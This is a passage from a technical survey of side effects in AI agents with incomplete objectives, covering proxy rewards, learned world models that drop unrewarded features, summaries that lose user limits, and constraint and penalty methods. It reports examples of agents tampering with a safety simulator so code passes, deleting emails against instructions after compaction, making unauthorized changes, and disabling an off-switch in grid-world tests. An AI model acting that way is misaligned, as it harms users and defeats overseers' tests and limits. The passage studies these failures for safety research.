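The last model from Cross and colleagues returns to valued attributes, but now the proxy includes all of them and increases with each. It can be wrong only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. The researchers prove that if the set of feasible states is bounded, then for every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind leads the agent to that state. For example, an agent that runs a restaurant might sacrifice customer satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible, even though its proxy rewards both.

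In the office example, suppose the designer's proxy is x + ½y, which gives the building half the weight it deserves at the start. Moving a unit of budget from the building to deliveries always adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts ½, so the robot still pushes y down to b. With b = −2, utility is −7.52, the same as if the designer had left the building out. Suppose instead that the proxy is −e^(−x) − ½e^(−y), which has the same wrong weight but the right diminishing returns. The robot then stops at x = 0.35 and y = −0.35, and utility is −2.12. In this case, the wrong weight does much less harm than treating each further loss to the building as no worse than the last.

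Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every incomplete proxy, whereas Cross and colleagues prove only that some bad proxy exists among those that pass a test. They acknowledge that their result does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy, and that the proxy with the spike is unnatural.

### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer to a claim about typical objectives. It considers a very capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent manages the software of an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.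 This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would hardly ever succeed in making these changes or creating this risk.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as an arbitrary objective becomes less likely to lead to a good outcome. The other is 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Suppose outcomes have a value of at most 1, performance of at least 0.5 counts as safe, and optimizing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits, which is only 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by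 supposing that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a similar one. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. People's preferences presumably have more structure than this, which would make them easier to convey.

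Weaker optimization can be better in this setting. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can produce better results than acting without any, if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a trained system close to its original behavior or by stopping training early. Cross and colleagues favor designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best.

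### When leaving something out does no damage

Theorem 1 relies on a cost that rises with every attribute, so that giving up some of one thing always frees resources for another. If two things do not draw on a shared resource, the agent gains nothing by lowering the one its objective omits. Economists knew this long before the work on AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill tested skills. If the school could assign the two kinds of teaching to different teachers at different times of day, drilling would no longer take time away from the rest. Even without a shared resource, an objective may permit harm, as it did when Move and Glide tied.

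An omitted attribute can also improve along with the ones in the proxy. Wang and Huang give the example of effort spent on reasoning, which can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so coherence improves even if nobody scores it. This reduces the neglect of unscored aspects, but some neglect remains unless they are perfectly correlated with scored ones. In other cases, people may want the agent to give up the omitted attribute. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. A unit of resources is always worth twice as much in y as in x, so moving everything into y also maximizes true utility, whatever the lower limits are.

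Finally, the attribute may already be near its lower limit. If the condition of the office building could fall only to −0.1, maximizing deliveries would reduce utility from −2 to −2.01. Some limits of this kind are physical, and others come from outside, as when inspectors close a building before it becomes dangerous. A designer can also forbid the robot from letting an attribute fall below a certain level, but only if someone has thought of that attribute and can measure it.

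## Learned world models and compressed states that keep only what the task needs

In the examples so far, a person or a planning algorithm chose which features to leave out. Many current agents instead learn a model of their surroundings from experience, usually with a neural network. The designers choose a loss, a number that measures the network's errors, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Broadly, the network keeps a feature if keeping it lowers the loss.

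To compare losses, suppose the courier robot has a camera and two gears. Both gears get it down the corridor in the same time, but high gear leaks oil onto the floor. The oil doesn't affect the robot's wheels or its reward, but people slip on it. The camera shows the oil as a dark patch. An exact abstraction would drop the oil, just as it dropped the bit z.

### Value equivalence

The usual way to learn a model is to make its predictions of the next state as accurate as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model that gets its planner's calculations right. The basic calculation is the Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, it is

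T_π v(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γv(s′),

taken over the actions a that π chooses in s and the next states s′ that follow. Repeating the update, from any starting v, leads to the value of π. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy in the first set and every function in the second.

The choice of these sets determines what the model may get wrong. Suppose the robot's progress x has four possible values and the floor is clean or oily, which gives eight states, and the two gears are the only actions. The transition probabilities then contain 8 × 2 × 7 = 112 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove that requiring value equivalence for m independent policies and k independent functions leaves at most

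|S| × (|S||A| − mk)

of them free, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Take the two policies "always high gear" and "always low gear," and four independent functions that depend only on x. Up to 64 numbers remain free, and they describe what each action does to the floor. A model in which the floor never gets oily produces exactly the same updates as the true one.

Adding a fifth function, equal to 1 when the floor is oily and 0 when it is clean, rules out the false model. For high gear on a clean floor with γ = 0.9, the true update includes 0.9 for the oil, while the false model's update includes 0. The limit falls to 48 free numbers, and with eight independent functions only the true model is left. As with the lists of rewards in the section on the 2016 theorem, the requirement extends to every weighted sum of the chosen functions, but someone still has to include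 a function that tracks the oil.

There are good reasons to keep the sets small. Grimm and colleagues prove that if an agent can represent only some models, the most accurate of these by the usual statistical standard may not be value equivalent, even when another one is. They see their principle in MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the ability to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task as part of the method's appeal.

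### Learned bisimulation

Value equivalence only allows a model to be wrong about the oil, whereas learned bisimulation trains the network to discard information about it. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), an encoder network turns each image into a short list of numbers, its code. Training compares pairs of images and moves the distance between their codes toward the difference in rewards plus γ times the distance between the predicted next codes. This target is modeled on Ferns and colleagues' distance from 2004.

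If two images show the same spot in the corridor, one with oil on the floor and one without, and the robot is in low gear in both, the rewards are equal and the next two images will again differ only in the oil. If the codes of such pairs are a distance D apart, the target for that distance is 0 + 0.9D. Each round of training that meets its target therefore shrinks the distance by 10 percent, and after 44 such rounds less than 1 percent of it is left.

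The same mechanism can also erase information the task needs. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) considers tasks whose rewards are mostly zero or nearly constant. If every image in the data earns the same reward, a model can meet every target perfectly by giving all the images the same code.

### Losses that favor keeping the oil

A model trained to reconstruct its observations has to redraw the image from its code, and a common loss is the squared error summed over the pixels. Suppose the oil covers 20 pixels and changes the brightness of each by 0.5. If clean and oily floors are equally common, a model with no record of the oil does best by guessing the midpoint. It is then off by 0.25 on each of these pixels, which adds 20 × 0.25² = 1.25 to the loss. Recording the oil in the code removes this error.

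But a tree's shadow that comes and goes over 800 pixels with the same contrast adds 50 to the loss, forty times as much as the oil. If the code has room for only one of them, training will favor the shadow. The loss depends on how much a feature changes the picture, so a transparent spill could be just as slippery and add almost nothing. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* notes that reconstruction produces reusable representations but can store unnecessary or distracting details. Judged only by the delivery reward, the oil is one of those details.

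Another approach keeps information about what the agent can control. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) takes this approach, and related methods train a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Since both gears move the robot equally far, a fresh oil leak is the only visible sign that it used high gear. A network that ignores the oil can only guess the gear, so the loss rewards keeping information about the leak. Oil dripped by another machine doesn't help identify the robot's action, so the loss doesn't reward keeping information about it.

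### Partial models

Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, recommend leaving features out on purpose. They define the relevant features as those necessary and sufficient for a value-equivalent model, which here means a model whose optimal policies are also optimal in the real environment. In their example, a squirrel has to reach a nut without being caught by a hawk that flies back and forth overhead. The relevant features are the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction, so the minimal model omits the weather, the wind and a passing cloud. Their first theorem is that planning with such a model loses no value, which follows directly from the definition.

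Two training rules have been suggested for neural networks, which have to find the relevant features themselves. The first is to let only the value estimates shape the encoder. Oil doesn't change the value of any state, so this training doesn't favor keeping information about it. The second is to train in many environments where the irrelevant features vary and the relevant ones stay the same. If some training corridors are oily and others clean, and the rewards are the same in both, the agent learns to ignore oil, just as it would ignore the color of the walls.

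The rules make agents more robust. In one test, an agent had to cross a room while colored balls moved around in another room it didn't need to enter. An agent with ordinary training failed completely when the researchers removed the balls, although the route had not changed. An agent trained by both rules still reached the goal, and coped with balls and boxes in colors it had never seen. Ignoring the other room is right when it contains balls, but the same training would teach an agent to ignore people there if they had no effect on its reward.

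### Coarser states for longer skills

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* applies bisimulation to an agent that plans with skills, which are short routines such as walking to the next corner. The abstract state needs to predict only the total reward during each skill and the abstract state in which the skill ends. The paper proves that combining skills into longer ones never requires a finer abstraction and can allow a coarser one.

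The researchers tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using probes, which are small networks trained to predict a feature from the abstract state. With skills of 20 steps, the abstract state carried at most 56 bits of information, and the probe accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the robot's position. With skills of 5 steps and a looser limit on information, the abstract state carried at most 121 bits, and the probe accounted for 90 percent. At the same number of bits, the abstract state kept more information about position and less about joint angles and velocities when skills were longer. On six standard navigation and manipulation tasks, the method had the second-best average rank of the seven tested.

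Training also includes reconstruction, but this need not preserve the oil in the abstract state. The researchers give the network that redraws the observations access to the earlier history so that the abstract state need not carry distracting details. An old patch of oil is already in that history, and the skill reveals whether a new one will appear. Long skills can hide other harms too. If the robot brushes against someone halfway through a skill, with no effect on the reward or on where the skill ends, the planner's model need not contain the contact.

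The encoder is not given the agent's current goal, which could help because a single abstraction then has to work for every goal in training. If one of those goals were a clean floor, the abstract state would have to include the oil.

Rosas penalizes information directly, using a loss that adds the number of bits the abstract states and actions carry to β times a measure of how much the abstraction distorts rewards and later values. Remembering whether the floor is oily takes up to one bit and doesn't reduce the distortion, so it raises the loss whatever β is. In the Taxi problem, the first abstraction that allowed optimal performance kept, in effect, 16 percent of the state-action pairs, compared with 33 percent for an exact method that can also merge actions. In a second experiment, the agent had to keep a ring of up to seven computers running. Rosas found that the abstract states contained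 mostly information about how many computers had failed and which neighboring ones had failed together.

### Summaries for language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model usually receives the whole history of its task as text at every step. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) replace this history with a short record. After each step, a program updates the record from the latest action and observation, and the agent sees only the record and its instructions. Another language model proposes changes to the program, and a search procedure keeps the best versions.

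A record is sufficient if the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often with it as with the full history. Among sufficient records, the search favors those with fewer tokens (words or pieces of words). Chittepu and colleagues also considered requiring the agent to choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as it would with the full history. They prove that this condition is stricter, since it guarantees a similar success rate but does not follow from one. For example, an agent that closes the refrigerator when given the full history but leaves it open when given the record would still pass the success-rate test if it finished its tasks as often.

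The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked on household and science tasks in two text-based simulations. When the agent had to find an object and put it somewhere, the record cut the text it read per step from 281 tokens to 82, while its success rate fell from 100 to 96 percent. For two of the ten task types, the search found nothing much better than keeping the last 40 steps. Across 254 new tasks, each run three times, the researchers detected no systematic difference in success.

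If the record included a five-token note about oil on the floor at every step, the program's score would fall by 5 × 0.0005 = 0.0025. The search would favor deleting the note unless it improved success. The instructions for the model that writes the programs also include "Prune fields whose usefulness has passed." The resulting record contains little excess. When the researchers hid parts of it from the agent, hiding seven of the eight groups of fields significantly reduced success, by up to 36 percentage points. A person can at least read the programs to check whether the record includes oil, which is much harder with a neural network's codes.

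| Method | What it preserves | Objective | Unrewarded features in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alver and Precup | optimal value | reaching a goal | moving obstacles in another room, as distractions |
| *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* | reward and outcome of each skill | reaching any of the training goals | the robot's joint angles and velocities |
| Rosas | rewards and later values, within a tolerance | the reward of each task | none among the features examined |
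| Chittepu and colleagues | at least 90 percent of the success rate | finishing the task | none; only success and tokens counted |

In the first two rows, the researchers counted it as a success when the agent ignored the unrewarded features. None of the tests included a feature whose neglect would harm someone.

### When a summary drops the user's limits

Ordinary language-model agents compress more crudely. When a session approaches the maximum length a model can read, the software has a model summarize the session and continues from the summary, which developers call compaction. Users often set limits during a session, such as not deleting anything without approval. These limits resemble unrewarded features, because the agent can finish the task without them.

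Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how compaction affects task scores and what it leaves out. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not differ measurably whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens, at 380,000 or in between. But in a benchmark where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules exist only in the conversation.

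An agent may act differently when a summary drops a limit the user set. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a neutral prompt such as "continue," it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model well behind the current best.

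*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening the text from the effect of omitting the user's limits. Agents overstepped the limits in 87 percent of cases when the summary omitted them, and never when it preserved them. Wang and colleagues therefore extract the limits separately and attach them to the summary. This preserved over 90 percent of the limits, compared with an average of 17 percent for the methods they tested. It works only for stated limits, so it would not help with the oil if nobody had mentioned it.

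### Learned planning models as a threat and a help

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue that learning a model can make side effects more likely even when the model contains the relevant features. They study symbolic planning, where a state is a list of facts, such as whether a vase is broken. People who build such a model by hand usually write its goal at the same time, so they know what the model contains and have thought about what should not change. Someone who writes a goal for a learned model may not know what the model contains or have thought about what should not change.

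They describe six ways a goal can end up incomplete. The person may not think of the vase, may misunderstand what a fact in the model means, or may not know that the model has a fact about vases. The model may have no such fact, or may wrongly predict that the vase will survive. Finally, an untrained user may expect the planner to fill in gaps with common sense. Someone who built the model by hand would be less likely to overlook the vase, misread a fact or be unaware of one. Learned models may also bring in more untrained users.

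The same authors think learned models could help, because a general-purpose model might have a very large vocabulary. In an example from their earlier work, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil, which blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's goal is only to reach the factory, but the model includes which squares are oily and how oil affects the animals. A planner can therefore look for a plan that leaves the animals able to reach their own goals, and the best such plan includes cleaning a few squares.

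People wrote that model by hand and deliberately included the oil. If the oil does not hinder the truck, a model trained for value equivalence or bisimulation on the truck's goal can leave it out. Most of the methods in this section are designed to omit effects that the objective does not require. Klassen and colleagues call for models that learn more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires, and say that safety methods will otherwise be inadequate on learned representations.

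### Do pretrained models already know about the oil?

Large models might supply the missing effects. Before a developer gives such a model any task, it has learned from enormous amounts of text, and often images, in which people slip on oil and complain about broken vases. On this view, omitting oil from the task reward matters little, because the model already has a concept of it.

Researchers can look for such knowledge inside a model. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) examines OpenVLA, a robot controller built on the language model Llama 2. The researchers train probes on each of 33 layers to predict 224 facts about objects, such as whether one object is on another, whether a container is open and whether an appliance is on. A probe that predicts a fact well shows that the layer carries that information, but not that the robot's actions depend on it.

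A system represents a feature if its internal state differs when the feature differs. Here, a system cares about a feature if it would give up some task performance because of it. The coffee robot's full 128-state model represented the scuffed floor, but the planner did not care about it. The email experiment shows the same gap between representing and caring in a language model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction not to delete anything right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

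Newer benchmarks measure this gap by scoring unrequested changes separately from task success. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent does what the user asked but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. It warns that users may miss the damage because the apparent success reassures them.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each model received the complete starting state as text, so no abstraction hid anything from it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and some agents also comment on a linked internal ticket. In another, the user asks the agent to forward an email, but two emails fit the description, so the agent should ask which one.

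The models achieved the goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2 percent. Ambiguous requests account for many of the unauthorized changes. When the request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of runs, despite instructions to ask. The share of successful runs with an unauthorized change was 12.8 percent, but this figure is inflated because the benchmark automatically counts the goal of an ambiguous task as met. For clear requests, the share was 4.1 percent.

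This low figure is evidence for the pretrained-knowledge reply. The agents left the rest of the office alone in about 96 percent of successful runs on clear requests, without being given a list of everything they should not touch. A planner that did not distinguish Move from Glide had no such tendency. But task success is a poor guide to how strong the tendency is. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88 percent of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9 percent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent. Several of the models now have newer versions, and a higher success rate alone would not show that they are more careful.

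The benchmark measures whether a change was authorized, not how much harm it did. For each task, its designers listed the changes the user had authorized, and the scoring program counts nearly any other change as a violation, including changes nobody foresaw.

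## Limits on what a plan may change

A planner can apply a similar rule before it acts, by searching only among plans that leave certain things alone. This guarantee holds whether or not the protected things earn any reward. It can also hold from the first day of work, whereas a robot that learns penalties from complaints has to receive some first. But someone has to specify what the planner must leave alone, and existing methods differ mainly in how they specify it.

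### Constraints that outrank the goal

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes up Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one example, a software agent's user wants disk usage below 90 percent, and the agent achieves this by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

They proposed two kinds of constraint. The stronger one, dont-disturb, takes a condition C and overrides the user's goal. A plan satisfies it if every instance of C that is true at the start is still true after each action. To protect files, the user can define C as the condition that a file has a copy on tape or still exists.

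The agent has to avoid new violations of C, but it does not have to make C true. Suppose C is the condition that other people cannot read a certain file. If they already can, the agent may leave the file as it is. Constraints of this kind never contradict one another, because a plan that does nothing satisfies all of them.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. When it finds a conflict, it has four options:

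1. Accept the action anyway, if the effect was already true at the start.
2. If the effect occurs only under some condition, make sure that condition is false.
3. Make another part of the constraint true, for instance by copying the file to tape first.
4. Reject the action and look for another.

Only the last two options work for deleting a file without a backup. If the planner finds no acceptable plan, the agent refuses the user's request.

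The weaker constraint, restore, requires only that the condition be true again at the end, and the user's goal takes priority over it. For example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again. The planner first finds a plan that satisfies the stronger constraints, then adds cleanup goals and abandons any it cannot achieve.

These limits depend on the action descriptions, which Weld and Etzioni require to list every change an action makes. They also assume that the agent knows the initial state completely and that only its actions change the world. If the description of a compression command omits that the command deletes the original, the planner finds no conflict. The coffee robot's planner likewise predicted a clean floor when the description of Move omitted scuffing.

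### Forbidding whatever nobody has allowed

A user of dont-disturb has to think of each thing worth protecting. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) instead makes protection the default. Some features are known to be free, which means the robot may change them, and others are known to be locked, which means it must not. The robot treats the rest, whose status is unknown, as locked until a person says otherwise.

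The best policy under this rule is called safely optimal. The planner can find it with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, whose variables are the policy's occupancy measure. Here x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. The planner maximizes

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

under two conditions. First, the visits must fit the dynamics, so for every state s′,

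Σ x(s′, a′) = [1 if s′ is the starting state, otherwise 0] + γ Σ x(s, a) Pr(s′ | s, a).

Second, x(s, a) must be 0 in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

Suppose the harm function h is zero as long as all locked and unknown features keep their initial values. A safely optimal policy then causes no harm, however large h is in other states. None of the value-loss bounds could guarantee this.

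In the scuffed-floor example, suppose the designer declares the coffee robot's six original features free and says nothing about the floor. Move leads to a state with a scuffed floor, so the second condition rules it out. The robot glides instead, even if Glide is slightly less reliable, and the harm is 0 for any value of c.

This kind of protection is compatible with a small model. Since the floor never changes under a safe policy, the planner can first remove Move and then delete the floor from the state. This leaves the same 8 states as before, and the bound of 3.8 now limits the loss compared with the best policy that never scuffs the floor. If the planner deletes the floor first, there is no longer any way to state the constraint. If an action does damage only in some states, as with the varnished corridors, the small model has to keep the features that distinguish those states from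 the others.

A feature is "unknown" only in the sense that the robot does not know whether it may change that feature. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot knows the complete MDP, including how every feature changes. A feature missing from that model is not classed as free, locked or unknown, and the planner behaves as if it were free.

### Choosing what to ask

Treating unknown features as locked can make the robot slow, so Zhang and colleagues let it ask the person one question about at most k features. In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and others involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile.

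The robot first works out which features to ask about. It plans as if it could change everything and notes which features that plan changes. It then locks different combinations of those features and plans again, until no new features turn up. In the example, this leaves the carpet, one door and two boxes. These four features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the algorithm skips the redundant ones and plans for only five. The robot never asks about a third box and a third door, because no answer about them would change the best route.

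The robot then chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose, in a simplified version with one box, that it has four routes.

| Route | What it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 8 |
| Past the moved box and through the door | box, door | 10 |
| Around the box and through the door | door | 14 |
| The long way round | nothing | 20 |

The robot may ask about two features. For each pair, it looks for the set of permissions under which choosing that pair would have the highest regret, compared with the best pair it could have chosen.

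| Question | Worst case | Steps after this question | Steps after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | only box and door allowed | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Carpet and box | only box and door allowed | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Box and door | only carpet allowed | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The robot therefore asks about the carpet and the door. This method needs no estimate of how likely the person is to say yes. If the robot knew that the person almost certainly minds about the carpet, asking about the box and the door would be better on average.

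Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random 6 × 6 grids with ten carpets each. Their algorithm always found a question as good as exhaustive search did, in much less time. An existing greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but it did worse than their algorithm as that number grew. When the robot could ask about nearly all the unknown features, even random questions worked well.

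These tests measure the quality of the robot's questions. Safety does not depend on that quality, because even after a bad question the robot follows a policy that changes only what it knows it is free to change. Crude approximations are therefore reasonable for choosing questions in large problems.

In every test grid, the robot knew a safe route before asking any questions. A follow-up by the same group, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), drops this assumption. The robot now tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

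### Minimizing changes, or what others lose

Some tasks are impossible without unwanted changes. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, therefore minimize side effects instead of forbidding them. They work with symbolic planning and consider three quantities:

- the number of facts the plan changes that the goal did not mention;
- the number of goals that other agents could reach before the plan but cannot reach after it;
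- the number of other agents' plans that no longer achieve their goals.

A designer can give some goals or plans more weight than others, for instance because they are more likely or more important.

The paper turns each of these into an ordinary planning problem with costs. To minimize changed facts, it requires the planner to take one bookkeeping action per fact after reaching its goal. The action has cost 0 if the fact has its original value and cost 1 otherwise, so the lowest-cost plan changes the fewest facts. To minimize lost goals, the planner saves the final state and tries to reach each of the other agents' goals from there, resetting the state after each attempt. Each goal it gives up on adds to the plan's cost.

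In the previous section's example, a truck leaks oil and blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. The animals have three possible goals, and the truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and made all three goals unreachable. Minimizing changed facts reduced the number to 13, but all three goals stayed unreachable. Minimizing lost goals left only one unreachable. A cleaned square counts as one fact wherever it is, so minimizing changed facts does not favor cleaning the squares the animals need.

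The experiments covered twelve problems. Two of them only add irrelevant objects to a third, and the totals for the other ten are:

| What the planner minimized | Facts changed | Others' plans blocked (of 52) | Others' goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own task's cost | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

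In one problem, the plan with the fewest changes altered two facts instead of six, but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable. Counting changes is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what other agents want to do. Using that knowledge to minimize blocked goals took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

The result is the best plan for the listed goals, but Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting those goals could disrupt unlisted ones. Their planner also considers only the next goal each agent might pursue, and assumes that the other agents wait until it has finished. Klassen and colleagues also point out that symbols chosen for one specific problem may be unable to represent side effects at all.

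### Charging for changes in ability

Designers may not know what others want to do, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of goals with auxiliary rewards, which the designer can generate at random. They observe that serious damage tends to interfere with many objectives at once. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce almost anything. An agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary objectives may therefore also stay able to pursue the correct one, which the designer failed to write down.

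Let Q_i(s, a) be the value, under auxiliary reward i, of taking action a in state s and then doing whatever is best for that reward. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes the discounted sum of

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is the stated reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. The upper sum measures how much the action changes what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing. The lower one puts the result on a common scale. This method is called attainable utility preservation.

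The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that lets people shut it down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling the switch.

Turner and colleagues also had to choose what to compare an action with. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it had never acted may undo its own good work. For example, after rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it is penalized for as long as the vase is intact, so it puts the vase back. The formula avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

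The researchers tested these choices in five small grid worlds. The table includes relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | no penalty |
| Bumping into a person | no penalty |
| Disabling the off-switch | no penalty; losses only; comparison with the start; relative reachability; learning without a model |
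| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | comparison with never acting; relative reachability |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | comparison with the start |

The full method, which used a perfect model to look several steps ahead, passed all five tests. The agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards, although five were enough in the crate test. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch because it compared acting with doing nothing for only one step. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so waiting hardly changes what it can achieve. With γ = 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is then 1 before scaling, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down.

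*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applies the idea to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earns reward for tasks such as creating gray cells in marked places. Green cells don't affect the reward, and any disturbance to them counts as a side effect. The agent has a single auxiliary reward instead of many random ones. A neural network compresses each image of the game to one number, which is used as that auxiliary reward.

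On the four tasks, the agent caused about 28, 39, 63 and 75 percent of the side effects of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. It earned more task reward than that agent on two tasks, about as much on one, and less on another. The researchers tested the agents in the same environments used for training. They also tried a simpler penalty on every difference from the starting state, which protected the green cells better on two of the three tasks where nothing appeared at random, and about as well on the third, but the agent earned less reward. On the task where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned none.

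The paper also proves a result that covers many rewards at once. Suppose the agent can reliably get from one state to another within k steps, and back again within k steps. Then, for every reward on states that lies between 0 and 1, the best achievable values in the two states differ by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.97 and k = 2, this is 1.97 out of a possible 33.3. An action the agent can quickly undo therefore has little effect on its ability to pursue any objective that depends on the described states, including objectives nobody has written down. But the theorem does not bound the damage from irreversible actions. It also does not show that a small penalty under the chosen auxiliary rewards means a small loss under the correct reward; the evidence for that is experimental.

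Attainable utility preservation also considers only the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. Shorter people cannot reach the object, but the penalty would be small because the robot still can.

### A price that does not grow with the harm

A penalty of this kind makes side effects more expensive without forbidding them. Suppose the coffee robot can also wait, and has one auxiliary reward, which pays 2 for each step on which the floor is clean and 1 for each step on which it is scuffed. With γ = 0.95, waiting on a clean floor has an auxiliary value of 2 × 20 = 40. Using Move has a value of 2 + 19 = 21, because the floor is scuffed from the next step on. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for the first Move is

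0.67 × (40 − 21) / 40 ≈ 0.32.

Glide leaves the floor clean and incurs no extra penalty, so the robot now prefers it, even if it is slightly less reliable. This improves on the original objective. But if Glide is not available, the robot will accept a one-time penalty of 0.32 to bring coffee that is worth 0.8 per step. The harm is then 19c, as before, and the penalty does not depend on c. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' constraint, the penalty allows unlimited harm even when the model represents the floor.

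### When the auxiliary rewards leave out the feature

The penalty disappears altogether if the auxiliary rewards depend only on an abstract state that omits the feature. To see why, take the states (x, z) from the section on the 2016 theorem, where the bit z does not affect how x changes. Let every auxiliary reward r_i depend only on x. The best achievable value under r_i then depends only on x too, so we can write it as V_i(x), and

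Q_i((x, z), a) = r_i(x) + γ × the average of V_i(x′),

where the average is over the next values x′ that can follow x and a. The bit z does not appear on the right-hand side.

Now suppose that action b sets z permanently to 1 and otherwise has the same effect as doing nothing. Then Q_i(s, b) = Q_i(s, ∅) for every auxiliary reward, and the penalty for b is

λ × 0 / Σ Q_i(s, ∅) = 0.

Adding auxiliary rewards or increasing λ does not help. If b instead has the same effect on x as some useful action a, the two actions incur equal penalties, and the change to z adds no penalty. In the coffee robot's 8-state model, Move and Glide therefore tie again.

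The result depends on z having no influence on x. If oil on the floor slowed the robot down, an agent that computed the auxiliary values in the full model would incur a penalty for leaking it, but only for the delay, not for the danger to people.

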